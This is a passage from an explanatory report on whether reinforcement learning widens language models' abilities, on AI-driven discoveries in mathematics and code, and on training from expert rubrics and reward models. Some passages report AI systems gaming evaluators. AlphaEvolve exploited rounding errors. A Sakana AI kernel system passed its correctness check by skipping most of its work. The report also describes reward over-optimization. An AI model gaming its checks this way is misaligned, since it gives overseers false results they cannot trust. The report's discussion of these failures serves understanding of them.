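Other studies report that reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier runs were too short and covered too few kinds of task. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions with checkable requirements. To keep the run stable, they penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself and periodically updated that copy. The trained model reliably solved some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. Coverage grew most where the starting model was weakest, and it hardly grew or even shrank on some mathematics tests where that model was already strong. Before this training, the starting model had also learned from the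 written reasoning of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, so it could already use some of that model's methods.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues, also in 2025, designed an experiment in which they knew exactly what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. They invented functions that transform strings of letters, gave them meaningless names and taught the model each one separately. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correctly computing compositions such as $f(g(x))$. The model learned to combine pairs of functions it had not practised together and to handle chains longer than any in its training. It had therefore learned a new procedure for chaining functions it already knew. Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems did not produce this ability.

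### How small gains multiply

Training can make a long solution feasible without teaching any new step. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.24\%$$

If training raises the accuracy of each step to 70%, the probability becomes

$$0.7^5 \approx 16.8\%$$

In the example from *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on each step slightly more than doubled, while success on the whole problem rose almost seventyfold.

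It would be hard to get there by training on the five-step problem itself. At a success rate of 0.24%, about 96% of groups of 16 attempts contain no correct solution and so leave the weights unchanged. If the developer trains on single steps instead, fewer than 1% of groups have no correct solution.

Wang and colleagues tested this with four invented systems of rules. In one, loosely based on the Enigma cipher machine, the model adds two three-letter codes position by position, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z, so A, C, Z plus B, B, C makes B, D, B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for 100 steps on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on those they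 solved. A model's accuracy on a long problem also tracked the product of its accuracies on the separate steps.

They describe this as a new capability, but Yue and colleagues could call it better selection. A model that solves a problem 0.24% of the time has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, so it may well count as incapable under the first definition. It has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, so the problem is within its reach under the second. The two camps disagree here only about how many attempts to allow.

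That choice stops mattering when a problem has more steps. With ten steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from about one in 170,000 to 2.8%. No developer would sample a hard problem 170,000 times to find a solution, so for practical purposes the trained model can do something the original couldn't.

Wang and colleagues also found that Llama and Gemma models lost accuracy on some single operations they had already mastered, while Qwen models lost little. The training objective is the average reward over all problems, so an update that adds 30 points to one skill and takes 10 from another still raises the average if both are equally common. Wang and colleagues had removed the division by $\sigma_r$ from the advantage. This gives rare successes less weight than in standard GRPO, which might therefore trade skills off differently.

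### Fewer methods, wider or narrower coverage

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at which methods a model uses to solve a problem. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps and compared it with the untrained model on 240 questions, with 16 answers from each model per question. A language model sorted the answers by basic approach, or route, such as searching through every possibility or reducing the problem to an equation.

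The trained model used an average of 2.66 routes per question, down from 3.24 before training. However, 12.7% of its answers followed a route that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the untrained model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the search range.

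Some of these routes were probably not new to the model, since a route it takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. A language model sorted the answers by route, so some differences between routes may reflect how it interpreted the answers.

Cheng and colleagues also measured pass@1024 on a range of tests. In mathematics, coverage often fell even though pass@1 rose, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle unlike any of the training problems, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in coverage on a programming test. On the 2025 AIME, training a Gemma model and the Qwen model on the same mathematics problems raised coverage for one and lowered it for the other.

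They explain changes in both directions with a simplified model in which solving a problem means choosing a strategy $z$ and then carrying it out. If $\pi_0(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the untrained model chooses strategy $z$ for problem $x$, then after long training it becomes

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(z \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(z \mid x)}{\sum_{z' \in S} \pi_0(z' \mid x)} \quad \text{for } z \in S, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

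The set $S$ contains the strategies that worked on the largest share of similar training problems. The model keeps its old preferences among these strategies and drops all others.

Suppose that before reinforcement learning a model chooses strategy A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%, and that B and C work best in training. Afterward, the model chooses B 97.5% of the time and C 2.5%. For a problem that only C can solve, the chance of success within 64 attempts rises from 47% to 80%. For a problem that needs A, it falls from almost certain to zero. Pass@k can therefore rise on some problems without the model learning a new strategy, so a higher pass@k on BoxNet is not enough to show that the model invented a way of solving it.

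The formula also shows how much the outcome of training depends on the choice of problems. A strategy that is useless on the training set may be the only one that works on other problems, but the reward does nothing to preserve it.

### Teacher solutions for unsolved problems

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can widen coverage where RLVR does not. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat the corresponding base model at every value of $k$ they tried. The student model does not need to find a solution first, because the training text contains one.

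Cai and colleagues used a small number of such solutions to get reinforcement learning started on problems where it had no signal. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and recorded when the first correct answer appeared. They chose 20 problems near the edge of the model's ability: 10 that it could solve, but usually only after more than 32 attempts, and 10 that were just too hard for it to solve in 256. A teacher model wrote detailed solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the student on these before continuing with ordinary GRPO. They did this three times, remeasuring the model's limits each time, so the student was fine-tuned on about 60 teacher solutions in all.

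Across five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, the new procedure raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points over the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed a problem in all 256 attempts, and the new procedure turned 226 of these into successes. But the number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed in about 38 cases where the starting models had succeeded.

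The size of the gain is less certain than these figures suggest, because some of the starting scores are implausibly low. Cai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B got none of the 2024 AIME problems right on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts, whereas DeepSeek reported about 86% for the same model. Perhaps a limit on answer length cut its reasoning short, or the grading program failed to recognise its answers. If so, some of the improvement may have come from learning to answer in a form that suited the test, as in the study by Du and colleagues. The counts of unsolved problems also don't match the published pass@256 scores for three of the five models before training and all five afterwards. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from those solutions and how much from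 reinforcement learning.

If the effect holds up, a checker with a few dozen worked solutions can do more than a checker alone. Another language model wrote the solutions here, but a human expert could write 60 in a few weeks.

### How the starting point affects the result

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that nobody can say whether reinforcement learning creates abilities without first saying what the model could do beforehand. Qu proposes two measurements for a given task: how often the model already produces a complete solution, and whether it can carry out each of the required skills separately. They define three regimes:

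| Regime | Complete solutions before training | Separate skills | What to expect from RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach of repeated sampling | Present | A large rise in pass@1 and little change at high $k$ |
| Composition-limited | Very rare or absent | Present | A rise in both if some attempts succeed during training, otherwise nothing |
| Acquisition-limited | Very rare or absent | At least one is missing | Little or nothing until other training supplies the skill |

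Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. The test problems were sequences of two to four operations that included both. Qu first gave three small models different kinds of supervised training and then trained all of them with the same 150 updates of GRPO. The table gives pass@1 before and after the GRPO stage:

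| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

After separate training on F and G, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single test sequence in 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning, both Qwen models stayed at zero, while Gemma improved enormously. The training logs suggest that Gemma improved because it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, in 64 attempts at each, before reinforcement learning. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 20,000 attempts, which was apparently enough to get learning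 started.

This reconciles the results of Yuan and colleagues with the failures of Qu's two Qwen models. A model that knows $f$ and $g$ can learn $f(g(x))$, but reinforcement learning can begin only if the model sometimes combines them correctly by chance. A hundred worked sequences were enough to get both Qwen models to do this.

Several of the other findings also involve different starting points. The base model in Yue and colleagues' controlled experiment could already solve 69% of the test problems within 256 attempts, and the one Du and colleagues studied could solve all 29 problems within 64. Both are cases of amplification, in which the model could hardly have gained much at high $k$. The models that Wang and colleagues trained could often carry out single steps but not chains of them. Cai and colleagues gave a teacher problems at or beyond the edge of the student's support, where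 plain RLVR has little or nothing to reward.

The evidence still conflicts on the general claim by Yue and colleagues that a trained model's reasoning stays bounded by that of its base model. Gemma's pass@64 on Qu's test rose from zero to 50%, and the original model might have needed many thousands of attempts per problem to match that. The claim is consistent with this result only if the base model is allowed an unrealistic number of attempts. The starting point also does not fully explain the results at high $k$. Coverage fell in many of the mathematics tests, and whether it falls also depends on the algorithm, the length of training and the mix of problems.

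Qu's measurements do not yet reliably predict results. Nothing in the scores on the test problems indicated that Gemma would succeed where the Qwen models failed. In another condition, models learned F separately but saw G only inside 300 mixed sequences. They scored close to zero on G by itself, which should have put them in the acquisition-limited regime, yet reinforcement learning raised their pass@1 from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. Evidently they could use G within a sequence, an ability that the separate test did not detect. Qu concedes that no one has yet shown that measuring the skills separately predicts anything that the rate of complete solutions doesn't.

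Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, trained for a few hundred steps or fewer. ProRL, the main exception, ran for longer but used one of the smallest models. Companies train much larger models on more varied tasks, but they seldom publish the intermediate versions that outsiders would need to compare pass@k before and after training. It is also unclear how long the gains continue within a single run. When Cheng and colleagues extended their two Qwen runs from 200 to 350 steps, the scores of the model trained only on mathematics kept rising by about the same amount for each doubling of computing time, while those of the model trained on mathematics and programming began to level off.

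## Discoveries in mathematics, programs and games without a laboratory

Games, mathematics and programming offer the clearest test of whether a system can discover anything without physical experiments, because a computer can use written rules to check whether a move, proof or program that nobody has seen before is correct. The pass@k studies compared a trained model with its base model to find out whether training had added abilities. Testing for discovery requires comparing a system's results with everything people already knew.

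### Self-play in Go and chess

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go from the rules alone. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. In both programs, a neural network takes a position and produces a probability $p_a$ for each legal move $a$, along with a forecast $v$ of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program searches ahead, using the probabilities to decide which lines of play to examine and the forecasts to judge where they lead. Let $\pi_a$ be the share of the search that went to move $a$, and $z$ the final result of the game. Apart from a small penalty for large weights, training minimizes

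$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

The first term ties the forecasts to real results, because the rules decide who won regardless of what the network predicted. The second term is the cross-entropy from pre-training, but its target is the outcome of the search instead of human text. The network therefore learns to imitate a stronger player, the same network with time to search. The next search starts from the improved network, so it is stronger again.

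After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network on the moves of human experts. That network predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse.

Self-play worked because the rules determined exactly which position followed any move, and every game had a definite result. Programs could also play many games quickly. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. Because the program's opponent was always about as strong as it was, it won about as often as it lost, and never got stuck, as RLVR does, on problems where every attempt fails.

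Few questions outside games have all these features. Nobody can write rules that determine what a cell will do next, a business plan has no definite winner, and a drug trial takes years. Mathematics has complete rules but no opponent of matching strength, and most attempts at a hard theorem fail.

Even in Go, self-play left weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by getting it to build circular groups of stones that it wrongly evaluated as safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but probably too few with such groups to correct the error.

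### Search with an evaluator

A Go program can list every legal move, but nobody can list every useful change to a computer program. A language model can propose plausible ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which the company described in 2025, combines such proposals with an automatic check:

1. People write an evaluator, a program that runs a candidate and returns a score. They also supply a starting program and mark the parts that may change.
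2. The system takes a program from its database and puts it in a prompt with other good programs and their scores.
3. A Gemini model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new version, often on easy tests first, so that bad candidates cost little.
5. The database keeps high-scoring programs, along with some weaker ones that work differently, and the next round starts from these.

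Suppose a better program needs ten changes, and the model independently proposes each of them in 1% of its attempts. It then has a $10^{-20}$ chance of proposing all ten at once. If each change raises the score by itself, the system needs about 100 attempts per change, or 1,000 in all. If the score rises only after all ten changes are made, the evaluator's scores can't guide the search toward them.

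AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. Anyone can verify the new method by expanding the 48 products and comparing the result with the definition of matrix multiplication. When the method is applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger n × n matrix, the number of operations grows as about $n^{2.79}$, compared with $n^{2.81}$ for Strassen's. The result was new but not revolutionary, because mathematicians already knew methods with much lower exponents for enormous matrices. About a month later, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version that doesn't need complex numbers.

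DeepMind's researchers had supplied the problem, the evaluator and a standard numerical search routine. AlphaEvolve improved the routine, which then found the method. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. Gemini's weights stayed fixed, so the discoveries were stored in AlphaEvolve's database and the model was no better at mathematics afterwards.

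### Running code as an experiment

DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to speed up a routine used in training Gemini by 23% on average. The routine's running time depends on how a particular chip moves data between its memory and processors, and engineers find it very hard to predict from the code alone. Timing the routine on the chip is a physical measurement, even though it happens in a data centre. In terms of the data processing inequality, this measurement can add information about the world that no text contained.

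When a program's output depends only on its code and input, running it adds no information in that sense, and neither does a proof. But running the program is often the only practical way to learn what it does. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine from a program's text whether it will ever stop.

Software is also unusual because the program being tested can be the same one customers will use, whereas a simulated enzyme may behave differently from the real one. Much AI research is software too, so a researcher can find out which of two ideas works better by running both instead of relying on a model's prediction.

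Tests of this kind still don't cover anything outside the computer. A developer can run a payment program to see whether it rejects an expired card, but has to show customers the error message to find out whether they understand it.

### AlphaProof and formal proof

Evaluators like AlphaEvolve's can confirm that a construction works, but they can't check an argument about infinitely many cases. Mathematicians can write such arguments in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues argue in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that language models are too unreliable to be fully useful in mathematical research, and that having them write formal proofs is one remedy.

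AlphaProof treats proving a theorem somewhat like a game. The position is the list of statements still to be proved, and a move is a line of Lean that simplifies or splits one of them. A network proposes moves and estimates how far the proof is from completion. When the search completes a proof, training makes the network more likely to propose the moves used in that proof.

AlphaProof needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving them, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement. For the hardest problems, it also generated many variations and trained on those before trying again.

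At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours in total. The solutions were not new mathematics, because the problem-setters already had solutions.

The following year, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. For one, about sets containing a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a new construction, another Google system proved that it works in general, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The mathematicians chose the problems, wrote the evaluators and decided which outputs were worth pursuing.

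### Open problems in 2026

Companies usually announce the problems their models solve and say less about the failures. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test that counts both. Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, to choose the unsolved ones he considered most significant and difficult. He picked 68, about a tenth of those still open in August 2026. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours to work, and had to produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

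GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
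| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's successes cost only a few thousand dollars, but nobody knew in advance which problems it could solve. The 172 attempts at the other problems produced nothing and brought the total cost to more than $220,000.

These solutions are good evidence that a model can solve a problem whose solution is not in its training data. Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 problems in August, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives June 2026 as the latest published training cutoff among the models it has tested. The models could draw on a lot of human mathematics, including an offline library of 476,000 papers. They could also run experiments on small cases using Python and SageMath, a computer algebra system.

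The score probably understates what the models can prove in ordinary prose. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalized.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the solutions came from a release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, about eleven for every family, and most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

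If OpenAI's accounts are accurate, people now contribute much less to each proof. In February, OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how staff suggested approaches to retry, passed on expert comments and chose among attempts. OpenAI published ten results in August, and *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the model with the mathematical arguments, while staff helped write the manuscripts and formalize the proofs. OpenAI says nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat that claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and replicate the results.

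### How much of it is confirmed

Only some of the October results have Lean proofs. One that does is the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, under the usual assumptions, for many optimization problems no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than a standard method does. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the computer science and combinatorics papers, marks the families that have a formalization and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

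Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error broke the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. Lean would reject a proof that depended on such an error, but if the proof hasn't been formalized, someone has to read the paper to check it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

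On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns sets containing a line segment in every direction. Another refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain logic problems must be, and has a public Lean proof. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are examining the result, but SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that their group does not consider its participation a certification.

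The third result is that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar reward each. On 10 November, five physicists whom OpenAI had asked to review the result said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the right problem. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which was still unpublished.

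### Whether the ideas are new

A valid proof of an open problem can consist mostly of other people's ideas. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. The model seems to have completed a long programme that Balaban started and few others had the patience to continue.

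The Unique Games proof, by contrast, seems hard to reconcile with the view that a model can only recombine what people have written. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the conjecture for many years, read the paper on the night of its release, and her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published her reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found the paper horribly written and said that it relies on a bizarre new code, built by a recursive construction, instead of the codes that specialists knew. "Recombine" could be defined to cover any argument built from known mathematics, but then human mathematicians only recombine too. Moshkovitz was giving a first reading, however, and Aaronson wrote at the time that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

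The novelty of a model's results is easy to overstate. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Bloom's site had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers. The same mistake is less likely with the 68 problems in Epoch AI's test, since Bloom chose them for their significance. Experts also told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from August used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

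A sharper dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether smooth fluid motion can break down. OpenAI published a solution in September. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, allege that the company accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the model had help from unpublished human work.

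### What a checker leaves open

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement matches what they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so if the person formalizing the theorem forgets to exclude it, $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$ is a valid disproof of the formal statement. For this reason, Bloom reviewed every statement that Epoch AI had formalized by machine. Epoch AI also uses a separate program to check that a submission proves the identical statement and adds no axioms.

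The formal proof may also differ from the written one. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the accompanying paper, so mathematicians who study the paper are not studying the argument the computer checked. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

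Proof checkers can verify that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem is worth proving. Lean accepts a proof that 3,417 + 5 = 3,422 just as it would accept a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes this point about the August results, which all had Lean proofs but still needed mathematicians to judge their importance.

Test suites are weaker than proofs because they cover only the cases someone thought of. A sorting program that deletes repeated entries passes every test that uses lists without repeats. When Jiawei Liu and colleagues (2023) expanded the tests for HumanEval, a popular set of short programming tasks, by a factor of about 80, models' scores fell by as much as 29%.

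Search makes flaws in an evaluator more dangerous because it keeps whatever scores well, including programs that do so by exploiting those flaws. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited rounding errors and other weaknesses in their evaluators, so they had to make the evaluators stricter.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write and improve kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on graphics chips. It reported that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Outside programmers soon found that one of the fastest was about three times slower than the standard version when it did the whole calculation. It had skipped most of the work and apparently passed the correctness check because the memory it returned still held the right answer from the reference program, which had run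 just before. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat, strengthened the evaluator and said it would revise its paper.

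## What expert feedback adds and where it stops

No program can check whether medical advice was sound or whether a research plan is worth following, so a person has to judge such output. Unlike a proof checker, a person can also give a model facts and methods missing from its training text. How much of this knowledge the model learns depends heavily on the form of the feedback.

### Five forms of feedback

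Suppose a model writes a protocol for measuring an enzyme's speed and leaves out the blank, a run without the enzyme that shows how fast the reaction goes by itself. A chemist could respond in five ways:

| Form | What the chemist provides | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A complete protocol of her own | Which parts of its own protocol were wrong |
| Preference | "Protocol A is better than protocol B" | Why, and whether either one is good |
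| Written critique | "You can't separate the enzyme's effect from the background reaction" | How to change the protocol |
| Scoring rubric | A list of criteria with points for each, such as "includes a blank" | How to meet a criterion it fails |
| Correction | The missing step, written into the model's own protocol | Which other protocols need the same step |

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. Ranking 16 answers from best to worst carries at most $\log_2(16!)$, or about 44 bits, and marking one answer against ten yes-or-no criteria carries at most ten. A correction can carry more because it contains text that the model was unlikely to write. If the model would have included the missing step only once in a million attempts, the correction supplies about 20 bits. Reinforcement learning would need about a million attempts to get one success to reward.

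### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

Demonstrations show what an expert does in the situations that experts get into. A model that makes a mistake may end up in a situation that no demonstration covers, where another mistake is more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse how quickly such errors build up. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a task, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice in situations the expert would meet. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. For a learner $\pi$ that imitates an expert $\pi^*$,

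$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 100. Since no step costs more than 1, this bound doesn't rule out failure at every step. Most tasks are more forgiving, but errors can still compound. If a learner has a 1% chance of making its first error at each step and never recovers from it, it goes wrong on about 37 of 100 steps on average.

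The remedy proposed by Ross and colleagues is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner attempt the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert say what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the learner, and repeat.

If the learner now errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations it gets into *itself*, then

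$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With $u = 1$, the extra cost is at most 1 instead of 100, ignoring a constant that comes from the algorithm. This comparison slightly favors DAgger, because a 1% error rate may be harder to reach in the messy situations a learner creates than in the tidy ones an expert creates. And if even the expert can't recover from a mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a dataset, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

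Fine-tuning a language model on expert transcripts is plain imitation in this sense, and an agent that issues 100 consecutive commands has many chances to depart from what the transcripts show. The teacher solutions in Cai and colleagues' study were closer to corrections, because the researchers chose problems that the student could rarely or never solve. DAgger is only guaranteed to bring the learner close to the expert, because the learner still learns to copy what the expert would do.

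### Turning judgements into rewards

Reinforcement learning uses far more attempts than an expert can read. Reading the 25,000 attempts in one step of Xiaomi's training run would take one person a working year, at five minutes per attempt. Developers therefore collect a limited number of judgements and use them to build an automatic scorer.

For preferences, the scorer is a reward model that gives each answer a number $r$. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

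$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If a reward model scores answer A 2 points higher than answer B, it predicts an 88% chance that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the model can rank two bad answers correctly even if its scores don't show that both are bad.

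A rubric becomes a reward more directly. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion $j$ a weight $w_j$ and have a language model, the judge, decide whether the answer meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In a second version, which worked better overall, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

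### Experiments with expert rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of using expert knowledge on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | Test score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, by imitation | 20.4% |
| A judge's score from 1 to 10, without guidance | 23.9% |
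| A judge's score based on comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Human-written rubrics did no better than rubrics that a model derived from reference answers. Performance fell by 3.9 percentage points without the reference answers, so the outside knowledge mattered, but it could come from either an answer or a rubric. Imitation was the least effective way to use that knowledge. GPT-4o-mini judged responses both in training and in the study's main evaluations, so part of the gain may come from learning what this judge scores highly.

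*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) involved physicians more heavily. GPT-5.1 drafted rubrics for 7,034 medical questions, and 111 physicians revised the drafts until two physicians had approved each one. Training on the approved rubrics raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on HealthBench-Hard from 5.2% to 22.9%, slightly above GPT-5.1-Instant's 20.8%. Because the rubrics combined GPT-5.1's drafts with the physicians' revisions, this gain doesn't show how much the physicians added.

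The physicians' work took 632 hours, or about five minutes per question, and cost $15,173. This included three of them choosing independently between two candidate answers. All three agreed on 55.2% of the questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. In an earlier pilot, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on answers that GPT-5.1 wrote to fit HealthBench rubrics. Its scores rose from 41.3% to about 52% on the training questions but showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 held-out questions.

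*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes using rubrics that a program extracted from published papers to train a model to write research plans. Machine-learning experts preferred its plans to the original model's in 70.0% of their judgements. However, the experts judged only the plans, and a plan that reads well may still fail in practice.

Model judges seem fairly trustworthy on ordinary answers. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), HealthBench's developers compared GPT-4.1 with physicians on 60,896 grading decisions, and GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the physicians' average agreement in five of seven themes. That reliability may not extend to a model that has trained for thousands of attempts against a judge, because its answers are no longer ordinary.

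### Over-optimization

A reward model is most accurate on answers similar to those that people compared. Training against it moves the language model towards high-scoring answers, including unfamiliar ones whose scores are too high. At first, the improvements outweigh these errors. Later, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

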